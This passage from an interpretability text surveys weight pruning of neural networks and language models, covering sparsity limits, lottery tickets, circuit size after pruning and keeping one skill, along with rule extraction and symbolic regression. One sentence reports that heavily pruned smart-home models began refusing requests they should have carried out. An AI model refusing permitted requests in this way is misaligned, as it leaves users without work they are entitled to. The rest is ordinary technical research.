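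Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. Deleting Wᵢⱼ changes neuron i's weighted sum by Wᵢⱼxⱼ on each token, and the squares of these changes add up to the square of Wanda's score, Sᵢⱼ². The score thus measures the damage to one neuron's sum rather than to the whole network's error. Perhaps for this reason, it works best when each weight is compared only with the other weights entering the same neuron.

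*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) revives Le Cun and colleagues' score. Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and the paper points out that this average can stand in for the second derivative. The resulting score estimates the change in the whole model's loss, so it can be used to rank all the model's weights together. Magnitude works poorly for this because some tables have smaller weights than others for reasons unrelated to importance. In one small model, ranking by magnitude removed nearly all the weights from some of the attention tables.

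### The lottery ticket hypothesis

If a small network is enough, training only the small one would take less computation. In the 2010s, researchers who trained pruned architectures from scratch usually got lower accuracy than they had before pruning. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the starting weights caused this. They hypothesised that a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy, in no more training steps, if it is trained alone from its original starting weights.

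To find these "winning tickets", they trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and repeated the process. Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 11% after ten rounds. On small image classifiers, they found winning tickets with at most 10–20% of the original weights. In a digit classifier, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With new random starting weights, the same connections learned more slowly than the full network.

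The original claim held less well for larger networks. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) recounts later work which found that resetting the weights to an early point in training gives more stable tickets than resetting them to the start. Training a large language model repeatedly is too expensive, so the methods below start from a finished model and keep its trained weights.

### How much of a language model can go

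Researchers usually report the damage to a language model as perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one-shot pruning still works well at 50–60% sparsity but much worse above that. Larger models lose less accuracy. At 50% sparsity, Sun and colleagues' method reduced LLaMA-7B's accuracy by almost six points but LLaMA-65B's by only 0.3.

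Training during or after pruning moves the limit a long way. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) adjusts the choice of weights and their values together while training on text, and was the previous best method at 90% sparsity and above. The two 2026 methods remove weights gradually and train the model between removals. Both use the schedule

S(t) = S_final · [1 − (1 − t/T)³]

where T is the length of the pruning phase. For a target of 90%, sparsity is already 79% halfway through, and the last and most harmful removals are spread over a long stretch of training. When Jang and colleagues instead removed 90% of the weights at once and then retrained, perplexity ended at 14.11 rather than 11.60. At 70% the schedule made almost no difference.

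The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model that many pruning papers use. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.47. The one-shot figures for SparseGPT, which prunes layer by layer using second derivatives, come from Jang and colleagues.

| Method | Training text (tokens) | 70% sparse | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, one-shot | none | 26.02 | 1,514 | 5,619 | failed |
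| *The Unseen Frontier* | 67 million | 13.20 | 26.97 | 38.91 | 55.94 |
| Randrianantenaina and colleagues | 67 million | 10.99 | 20.98 | 28.56 | 46.13 |
| Jang and colleagues | 67 million | 12.58 | 18.84 | 24.34 | 41.05 |
| Jang and colleagues | 524 million | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |

Additional training helped more than the choice between the two newest methods. Randrianantenaina and colleagues' method does have the advantage of needing much less memory, because it adjusts only a small set of weights at a time.

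Low perplexity can give too rosy a picture. With the larger training budget, Jang and colleagues' LLaMA-2-7B averaged 52.1% on seven multiple-choice tests at 70% sparsity, compared with 59.7% unpruned. At 99% it averaged 37.8%, and random guessing would get about 36%. Tasks where the model has to write out an answer suffered sooner. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, a newer model:

| Measure | Unpruned | 70% sparse | 90% | 95% | 99% |
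|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.93 | 9.00 | 13.49 | 16.08 | 23.39 |
| Grade-school maths problems correct | 87.6% | 28.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Factual questions correct | 25.9% | 14.4% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate afterward, and the model has to find the pay for 45 hours. The unpruned model correctly answers $460. The 70% sparse model works out the overtime rate of $12 but adds it once instead of five times, and answers $412. At 95% sparsity, the model only repeats pieces of the question.

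Jang and colleagues pruned base models and did nothing to restore these abilities, so targeted training might recover some of them. But retrained models can still deteriorate sharply. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) retrained pruned models to turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices. Ordinary models tolerated only a little pruning before their performance dropped sharply, while mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP blocks for each token, tolerated much more. The models lost the specifics of a command before they lost its general intent, and some heavily pruned ones began refusing requests they should have carried out. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) cites earlier evidence that with LLM-Pruner, another pruning tool, generated text becomes noticeably worse once pruning passes about 30%.

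An engineer may still prefer a heavily pruned model to a small one. OPT-1.3B with 90.5% of its weights removed has about as many weights as the unpruned OPT-125M and a slightly better perplexity (25.23 compared with 27.60). With software written for sparse matrices, the 95% sparse LLaMA-2-7B generated text 3.2 times as fast as the original and used about a sixth of the memory.

### Pruning the three-feature network

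The network from the previous section that stores three features in two neurons is small enough to show what such averages can miss. Its weights are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Magnitude pruning would first remove the two weights of −0.5. Pruning by units might remove neuron 2. The readout uses the same weights as the neurons, so it changes too:

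| Active features | Original readout | Without the two −0.5 weights | Without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.75, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.75) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0.75, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |

Without the two small weights, each feature is still readable alone. Features 1 and 2 are easier to read together than before, because the deleted weights caused the interference between them. But features 2 and 3 now depend entirely on neuron 2, where one contributes 0.87 and the other −0.87. When both are present, they cancel, and the network behaves as if neither were. Removing neuron 2 makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable.

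Suppose that each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, and that a reading above 0.4 counts as detecting it. The original network gets everything right on 99.9999% of inputs. Removing the two small weights lowers this only to 99.99%, but accuracy on inputs where features 2 and 3 are both active falls from 99% to zero.

Retraining the surviving weights would not solve the problem. Changing 0.87 and −0.87 to 1 and −1 restores the full reading for each feature alone, but the two features still cancel when both are active. If both weights have the same sign instead, each feature triggers the reading for the other.

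Something similar happens in real networks. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% of the weights of an image classifier without retraining it. Accuracy on American alligators, the worst-hit of the 100 classes examined, fell from 92% to 48%. Finding this kind of damage requires testing rare inputs and combinations separately.

### Why a prunable network can still be hard to read

Pruning scores measure how much a deletion harms the output, not whether each remaining weight is used for only one feature. In the example, pruning leaves neuron 1 with one feature, but neuron 2 still has two. The scale of large models is also a problem. If pruning removes 90% of a neuron's 4,096 inputs, understanding what the neuron does still requires making sense of about 410 inputs.

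The size of the pruned network also doesn't show how complicated the task is. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks spread their computation across however many weights they have. They trained networks of different widths on the same task, then removed the smallest weights from each layer, 2% at a time and without retraining, until accuracy had dropped by 5%. They call the share of weights left the effective density. If a task needs a fixed number of weights, doubling the number of weights in the network should halve its effective density.

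| Width of MLP, relative to standard | Total weights | Expected density if the core stayed the same size | Measured density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 100% | 70.6% |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 91.0% | 50.7% |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 592,400 | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 6.0% | 32.2% |

These MLPs classified handwritten digits and all trained to the same loss. The widest kept about 620,000 weights after pruning, more than the next-widest had before pruning. In residual networks (image classifiers whose blocks add to a running sum, as in a transformer), the density stayed between 53% and 55% at every width.

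Schoots and colleagues considered three explanations: weights that start small might stay small and unimportant, wider networks might learn different functions, or wider networks might use the extra room to separate features. Evidence for the first explanation differed between architectures. In one type of convolutional network, the smallest weights before training tended to remain the smallest in most layers, but in the first two layers of the wider MLPs, this happened less often than expected by chance. The researchers did not test the third explanation directly.

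The method probably overestimates how many weights a network needs, since a weight's size is an imperfect guide to its importance, and retraining would have allowed much more pruning. But the aim was to measure the solution training had found, rather than the smallest one possible. The result matters for interpretation because it suggests that, at least in these small classifiers, training does not leave a compact mechanism surrounded by unused weights.

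### Sparser weights without simpler circuits

Zhang tested directly whether pruning makes a network easier to understand, mainly using DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. It cuts each picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, either with Wanda or by magnitude, and then retrained the network to recover accuracy.

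This retraining, or finetuning, changes a network even if nobody prunes it. Zhang therefore also finetuned an unpruned copy in the same way. The comparison turned out to matter. The table shows the results for Wanda:

| | Original | Finetuned, unpruned | 70% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| Modularity gap of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
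| How well neurons single out a class (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |

The neurons singled out classes less well in the pruned models than in the original. Finetuning without pruning, the control, had at least as large an effect, so the drop is not evidence that pruning makes neurons less selective.

Pruning did make the weights more modular. To measure this, Zhang treated each MLP block as a graph with weights as its edges, and used an algorithm to split it into groups with few strong connections between them. The modularity gap is how much weaker the connections between groups are than in randomly shuffled copies. The gap doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%. Most of the increase came from the positions of the zeros. When the shuffled copies kept the zeros in place, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 rather than 0.54.

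In the more important test, Zhang used mean ablation to find a circuit for each of 100 classes that reproduces the model's decision about whether a picture belongs to that class. There are 74,160 nodes that can go into a circuit, including MLP neurons, parts of attention heads and coordinates of the running activations. An optimiser selects which nodes to keep by balancing accuracy against a penalty for each node it keeps.

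Comparing circuits from different models is tricky, because a circuit can be smaller simply by being less accurate. Zhang handled this by matching fidelity. The measure, Cohen's kappa, is the agreement between circuit and model beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement can mislead because some of it happens by chance. If the circuit and the model each answer "no" 95% of the time, independently, they agree on 90.5% of pictures, but κ is zero. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the compared models' circuits and trimmed every circuit to the smallest size that still reached it. For alligators, the original model's circuit had a κ of 0.72 and the least faithful circuit had 0.68, so the original model's circuit shrank from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

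Zhang also required each circuit to reproduce its model's own decisions, including mistakes, rather than the correct labels. In addition, Zhang limited the model's rescaling steps, which can amplify the few remaining nodes and make up for the missing ones. Without this limit, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller than the original's.

At matched fidelity, the original model's circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,000. Circuits in the Wanda-pruned models were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. In a separate comparison, finetuning alone added 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points. After pruning, circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much as before.

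The pruned circuits are far simpler by weight count, with about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%. But pruning removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits' share of the surviving weights rose slightly, from 22.8% to between 24% and 25%.

The evidence that pruning slightly enlarges circuits is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't shrink them. Pruned models are fragile, so their circuits might need extra nodes just to offset the damage from fixing other nodes at their averages. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes this way, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% sparse model about half, and the 90% sparse model almost none. When activations from other pictures replaced the averages, the 70% sparse model still needed larger circuits, but the 90% sparse model showed no clear difference. Circuits did not clearly shrink under any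 of the alternative settings.

Zhang also checked that the circuits captured what each class depends on. Zhang took models pruned to 70% without retraining and restored the deleted weights that lay inside a class's original circuit. With Wanda, this undid 93% of the damage to the model's confidence in the correct class, summed over all classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between random nodes, undid at most 42%. Restoring the alligator circuit's weights brought alligator accuracy from 48% back to 92%.

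The study tested only the removal of single weights in two related vision transformers, so the result may not hold for language models or for pruning whole units. Zhang suggests that pruning deletes weights from a computation that training has already organised, whereas a network trained to be sparse can organise its computation around that constraint. Experiments with such networks, covered in a later section, have produced smaller circuits.

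### Keeping one skill and dropping another

Pruning could also produce a specialist by keeping the parts that a model uses for one skill, such as programming, and deleting those it uses for everything else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found in *On the creation of narrow AI* that this works poorly when skills share neurons.

Michaud and colleagues began with an artificial task on rows of bits. Six control bits select among six subtasks, and each subtask involves three of eighteen other bits. The network has to report whether the number of ones among the selected bits is odd. They trained MLPs on the six subtasks separately and on two combinations, A (the first three subtasks together) and B (the other three). The two combinations share no bits, so a network could easily have processed them separately.

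Michaud and colleagues then tried to keep A and remove B. They scored each neuron by how much the loss on A changed without it, deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, and retrained briefly. Even when they pruned as much as they could while preserving A, they could often recover some of the network's ability on B. The retraining was too short to learn such a task from scratch, so part of the mechanism for B must have survived. The random starting weights strongly affected how entangled the skills were, and in some networks pruning removed B permanently.

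A penalty during extra training changed this. Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on A alone, adding to the loss

λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

where each group g holds all the weights into and out of one neuron, θᵢ is a weight in the group, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two neurons with weight vectors of length 1 cost 2 units. One neuron with the same total of squared weights has length 1.41 and costs only 1.41, so the penalty favours concentrating the work in fewer neurons. Weights that only B needs add to the penalty without reducing the loss on A, and they shrink. Afterwards the researchers could remove more neurons without losing A, and they could not recover B at any level of pruning.

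The benefit was smaller in a real language model. Michaud and colleagues pruned MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, while trying to preserve its predictions on Python code. The penalty made the loss rise more slowly as they removed neurons, but it made the model slightly worse from the start. Pruning without the penalty and then retraining was more efficient overall. For a given size and amount of data, this approach also worked better than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model.

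To choose neurons cheaply, they estimated each one's importance from first derivatives:

ŝ_g = |Σ_{i∈g} (∂L/∂θᵢ) θᵢ|

where L is the loss on Python code. Le Cun and colleagues could ignore first derivatives because their network was at a minimum of its own training error. A general model isn't normally at a minimum for Python code alone, so here they carry information.

After moderate retraining, however, deleting random neurons worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that they could find with their score. A better score might still reveal one, and retraining may repair the damage whichever neurons are deleted. They also tested the pruned language models only on Python, so it is unclear how much other knowledge the pruning removed.

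## Extracting rules and equations

Even after a network is pruned, someone still has to work out what it computes. Extracting rules or equations works best when the network represents each quantity in a known place. When information is spread over many neurons, exact rules tend to be numerous, and short rules may describe only the network's outputs.

### Reading rules off single neurons

In *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, Bologna and Hayashi (2017) divide extraction methods by what they examine. Decompositional methods analyse the weights and produce rules for each hidden and output neuron. Pedagogical methods learn rules from the network's outputs without examining its internals. Eclectic methods combine the two.

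To see how the neuron-by-neuron approach works, suppose neuron A has four inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). Inputs B, C and D have a weight of 2, input E has a weight of −2, and A turns on when the weighted sum exceeds 3. A search through all sets of inputs finds four conditions that guarantee this: B, C and D are all on, or E is off and any of the three pairs of B, C and D is on. But a neuron with 50 inputs has about a million billion sets to search.

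Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that such lists often have a simple structure. The four conditions above amount to "at least three of B, C, D and not-E". Their method looks for these M-of-N rules directly. It groups a neuron's incoming weights by size, replaces each weight with its group's average, and drops groups that can't affect whether the neuron turns on. It then retrains the thresholds and writes out what is left as rules.

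For example, a neuron might have three weights of about 6.1, four of about 1.1, and a threshold of 11. Two strong inputs add up to 12.2, which passes the threshold, but one strong input and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5. The weak inputs never change whether the neuron activates, so the rule is "at least two of the three strong inputs".

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA tasks. One was recognising promoters, the sites where a cell starts reading a gene, and the other was finding the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out. On the training examples, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for boundaries. A version of the subset search did worse (87% and 86%), even with more than 300 rules per task. When the network was wrong, however, the M-of-N rules agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time, which is a drawback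 for anyone trying to find out why it fails.

The method assumes that every neuron is almost fully on or off, and that training hasn't changed what it stands for. The second assumption was reasonable for these networks because Towell and Shavlik had built them from existing biological rules, with neurons for named concepts, before training them.

An ordinary network has no such names. In the mixed code from the first section, one neuron was on for the red circle and the blue square. A rule for that neuron can be exact, but if a later neuron's rule refers to it, that rule is unreadable until someone substitutes the earlier one. These substitutions multiply from layer to layer. Real activations also take intermediate values, so many different inputs can produce the same activation, as Bologna and Hayashi point out. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the differences between rules and network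 to the combined effect of weak connections that the rules leave out. In a distributed representation, those connections may carry much of the information.

### Learning rules from a network's answers

Pedagogical methods extract rules without examining the neurons, so the neurons don't need to be meaningful. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie trained an MLP to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements, then fitted a decision tree to the MLP's predictions. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if this measurement is above one threshold and that one is below another, the tumour is malignant".

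The tree yielded 14 rules, which were right in 89% of cases, compared with 94% for the MLP. Removing three rules raised their accuracy to 92%, and further selection cut the set to four without changing the accuracy. On a harder task, predicting diabetes, the MLP scored 77%, while the full set of 31 rules scored 72% and a selection of eight scored 73%.

The rules reproduce the tree exactly, but the tree only approximates the MLP. Alsowail and colleagues measure how good the approximation is by fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the MLP make the same prediction. Deleting rules to raise accuracy serves a different aim, because accuracy measures agreement with the correct diagnosis, even where the MLP gets it wrong.

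### Proving rules about a distributed network

Thrun's 1994 *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* proposed a method that uses the weights but doesn't require any neuron to have a meaning. The method, validity interval analysis, gives each neuron an interval in which its activation must lie. To prove a rule, it assumes that the rule fails for some input and narrows the intervals. If one becomes empty, no such input exists, so the rule is true of the network.

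Here is a small example. It uses ReLUs, although Thrun's networks used an S-shaped function. Two inputs, each between 0 and 1, feed two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the network answers "yes" if y is greater than 1. Neither neuron represents x₁ alone. The rule to prove is "if x₁ is at least 0.8, the answer is yes", whatever the value of x₂. To prove this by contradiction, we assume that x₁ is at least 0.8 and y is at most 1.

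| Step | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, from the inputs | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.8 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Backward, from y ≤ 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Backward, to the inputs | 0.8 to 1 | none possible | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 |

The forward step alone doesn't prove the rule, because it allows y to be as low as 0.8. The backward step uses the assumption about y. Since h₁ is at least 0.8 and the two activations add up to at most 1, h₂ is at most 0.2. So x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.2, and x₂ must be at least 0.6. But h₁ is at most 1, so x₂ is at most 0.2. These two bounds on x₂ contradict each other, which proves the rule.

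In this network the answer is "yes" whenever x₁ exceeds 0.5. The method can prove that too, but only by repeating the two phases. A lower bound of 0.6 on x₁ takes a second round, and bounds closer to 0.5 take more rounds. In larger networks, Thrun finds each new limit by linear programming, a standard way to maximise or minimise a weighted sum under linear constraints.

The method can miss true rules because it treats each layer separately. Suppose four neurons have the activations x₁, 1 − x₁, x₂ and 1 − x₂, which always add up to 2. The method records only that each activation lies between 0 and 1, so it can't rule out a sum below 1.9 and can't prove that the sum is always above 1.9. Thrun acknowledges that the method is too conservative and suggests optimising over several layers at once, which is harder to do reliably.

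To find rules worth proving, Thrun started from single examples, widened the ranges around each example's inputs a little at a time, and used the analysis to check after each step that the rule still held. Thrun tried this on a network with five hidden neurons that had learned to compute the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. Some positions are unsafe because the arm would hit the table. One rule was that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. This rule covered 17.1% of all joint configurations.

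Most of the others were much narrower:

| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, and each rule describes a box, so no finite number of rules can cover everything. The rules are exact where they apply, but 10,000 of them are hardly easier to understand than a network with five hidden neurons. Thrun doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". (Even deciding how good an extracted rule set can be is computationally hard in general, as a later section explains.)

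### Reading Boolean formulas from the weights

Thrun's rules describe what a distributed network does, but not how its neurons do it. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit explained how the neurons do it in small networks trained on logical formulas. Adler and Shavit had earlier designed networks by hand in which a set of neurons computes each AND. In the 2025 paper, they and Alistarh investigated whether ordinary training produces the same arrangement.

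The main example from Adler and colleagues is a network with 16 on/off inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It had to learn a formula that is true if any of eight ANDs is true, where each AND uses two of the inputs. The table of first-layer weights looked like noise at first. Adler and colleagues then reordered it, putting the two inputs of each AND side by side and separating neurons with a positive output weight, which push the answer towards "true", from those with a negative one.

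Among the neurons that push towards "true", the two inputs of an AND had almost identical weights. The neurons where both weights are positive form the code of that AND. These are three of the eight codes:

| AND | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x₃ and x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ and x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ and x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Each neuron in the first code computes roughly ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b), much as in the hand-designed networks, except that b is learned. Adler and colleagues call this feature channel coding. The neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 6, for example, belongs to all three codes in the table.

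Overlap between codes can cause false positives. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different ANDs, but both have positive weights on neurons 0 and 4, so turning on just these two inputs gives some evidence for "true". Neuron 3 counters this. Inputs 3 and 4 both activate it, and its negative output weight pushes the answer towards "false". Inputs 3 and 11, which belong to the same AND, have weights of opposite sign on neuron 3, so they largely cancel.

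This pattern makes it possible to recover the formula from the first-layer weights alone. The method takes the absolute value of every weight and, for each input, finds the other input whose absolute weights correlate most strongly with its own. It uses absolute values because partners' weights have matching signs on some neurons and opposite signs on others. The procedure therefore depends on the sizes of the weights, although the paper emphasises their signs. It recovered nearly every pair correctly whenever the network had seen enough data to learn the formula well.

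The network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, so it didn't need to share them. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes simply because they far outnumber codes with one neuron per AND. They haven't proved this, but it fits the evidence in an earlier section that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has more than enough of them.

Codes also explain when these networks stop learning. With four inputs in each AND, a neuron helps detect the AND if all four weights are positive. In the trained networks, about half the neurons had positive output weights, and about half of their incoming weights were positive. With j neurons, ℓ inputs and k ANDs, this leaves room for about

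(j/2) · (ℓ/2) / (4k) = jℓ / 16k

coding neurons per AND, ignoring overlaps. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 ANDs, that makes two. Errors began to appear when the measured number fell to between 1.5 and 2, and the networks seemed to have no alternative strategy.

In one case, researchers found from a network's weights that it had learned a different formula from the one they had trained it on. The training formula was an AND of ORs, such as "(x₃ or x₁₁) and (x₉ or x₁₂)" but with more pairs. The network learned to detect any pair with both inputs off and to output "false" if it found one. The two formulas are logically equivalent, so no test of inputs and outputs could have distinguished them.

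Adler and colleagues also tried a pattern-recognition task, in which a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons had to detect whether four neighbouring inputs were all on. Each possible position of the pattern had a code of about 13 neurons. A decoder that compared the hidden activations with these codes missed 7.7% of the patterns and raised false alarms on 6.8% of the other inputs, compared with 1.7% and 0.7% for the full network. The decoder also identified the patterns' exact positions in 83% of cases, although nobody had trained the network to report them.

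In all these experiments, the researchers knew what kind of feature to look for, but nobody has a list of a language model's features in advance. The pair-matching procedure assumes that the formula consists of pairs, and the pattern decoder assumes runs of four. Nearly all the networks in the experiments had a single hidden layer, and the work on deeper ones is preliminary.

### Searching for an equation

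Boolean formulas suit inputs that are on or off. For continuous quantities, researchers use symbolic regression, a search for a short equation that fits given inputs and outputs. The search usually imitates evolution by starting with random formulas, changing or recombining the better ones, adjusting their constants, and repeating. It keeps the formula with the smallest error at each level of complexity.

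Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe software that applies this to parts of a trained network. It records what goes into and comes out of a chosen part, searches for equations that connect the two, and can put the chosen equation in place of the original part. Complexity is the number of symbols in the formula, with some operations counted as more than one. To balance error against length, the search picks the formula with the highest score:

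score = −log(new error / previous error) / (new complexity − previous complexity)

The table shows some candidate formulas for one output of a network that had learned an inverse-square force. Here Δx and Δy are the distances between two particles along each axis, r is the straight-line distance between them, and m₂ is the mass of one of them. The formulas leave out overall constants, and the scores are calculated from the errors.

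| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂ Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂ (Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂ (Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The search chooses the formula with complexity 18 because the next one is longer and hardly more accurate. The chosen formula has the right form for an inverse-square law, since Δx/r³ equals 1/r² times the x-component of the unit direction vector.

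Symbolic regression works well with a few inputs and becomes impractical with many. If a formula must use each input once and combine them only by addition, subtraction and multiplication, there are 108 ways to write one with three inputs and about 350 trillion with ten. Many of these are duplicates, such as a + b and b + a, but the real search is far larger because it also includes constants, repeated inputs and other operations.

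A network can make the search easier by splitting the problem. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, give the example of an output z that depends on 100 groups of five measurements:

z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀))

When only z and the measurements are known, a search has to try every candidate for f with every candidate for g. With a billion candidates for each, that makes 10¹⁸ combinations. A network with one MLP for g and another for f supplies the missing intermediate values. The search can then fit each function separately, so it has to try only two billion candidates. With N candidates for each function, the number to try falls from N² to 2N. This reduction depends on knowing in advance that the problem splits into f and g.

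### Force laws in graph networks

Forces between particles fit this pattern, because the total force on a particle is the sum of the forces from all the others. Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, in which one MLP takes a pair of particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up all the messages to a particle, and a second MLP uses the sum to predict that particle's acceleration. The researchers trained the networks only to predict accelerations in simulated systems, without giving them the forces.

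The messages have to be closely related to the forces. Leave out the particle's mass for simplicity, and let φ be the function that turns messages into a force. One message e₁ must give one force, and the sum of two messages must give the sum of two forces. So

φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

which makes φ linear. If a message also has as many components as the force, and φ can be inverted, then each message is the true force multiplied by some matrix. Any invertible matrix will do, the same freedom of basis that the residual stream has. In two dimensions, each component of the message is therefore a mixture such as 0.6 times the horizontal force plus 1.4 times the vertical force. Its formula needs terms for both, which makes it longer than the formula for either force alone.

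The argument fails if the message has more components than the force. If each message has 100 components, many combinations of them may have no effect on the output of φ, and the force can be spread across all 100, mixed with irrelevant quantities. Cranmer and colleagues compared several ways of preventing this. One was a bottleneck, which limits the message to as many components as the simulation has dimensions. Another was an L1 penalty, which adds the average absolute size of the message components to the loss and pushes most of them towards zero.

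They took the components that varied most and checked how well a mixture of the true forces explained them. A value of 1 means completely, and 0 means not at all. These are the results in two dimensions:

| Force | 100 components | Bottleneck of 2 | 100 with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charge | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

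Once the force was confined to a few components, symbolic regression often found the right law. For springs, with the L1 penalty, it returned

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). The true spring force points along (Δx, Δy)/r and has a size proportional to r − 1, so the formula is a weighted sum of the force's two components. As the charge result shows, the L1 penalty didn't always work.

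Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment and added pruning as a method. During training, they gradually switched off the message components that varied least, until the number left matched the number of dimensions in the system. For each method, they made eight attempts to find a formula, covering two message components under each of four forces. A variant that Cranmer and colleagues had also used adds random noise to the messages and penalises departures from a standard bell curve.

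| Method | Correct form recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 100 components, no restriction | 4 |
| 100 components, noise and bell-curve penalty | 4 |
| 100 components, L1 penalty | 6 |
| Bottleneck of 2 | 8 |
| Pruning | 8 |

These counts include formulas with small defects, such as an extra constant or a missing Δy. Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to avoid needing to know the number of dimensions in advance. But in these experiments the pruning stopped at the correct number, so the results don't show how well it would work if nobody knew when to stop.

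Accurate predictions don't guarantee that an equation can be extracted. For electric charges, the unrestricted network had a slightly smaller error than the pruned one (18.2 compared with 19.4). But the search for formulas failed on both message components of the unrestricted network and succeeded on both in the pruned network, though one formula lacked Δy.

Even a correct formula can split the calculation differently from a textbook. In the 1/r and 1/r² systems, the formulas omitted the mass of the particle receiving the message. The first MLP had apparently learned accelerations rather than forces, so the second MLP didn't need to divide by mass. Both arrangements give the same predictions, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

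This result depends largely on the architecture, which makes the network compute something for each pair of particles and add up the results. Tan and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study in which Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on planetary orbits. Those models predicted the orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples, none of them Newton's.

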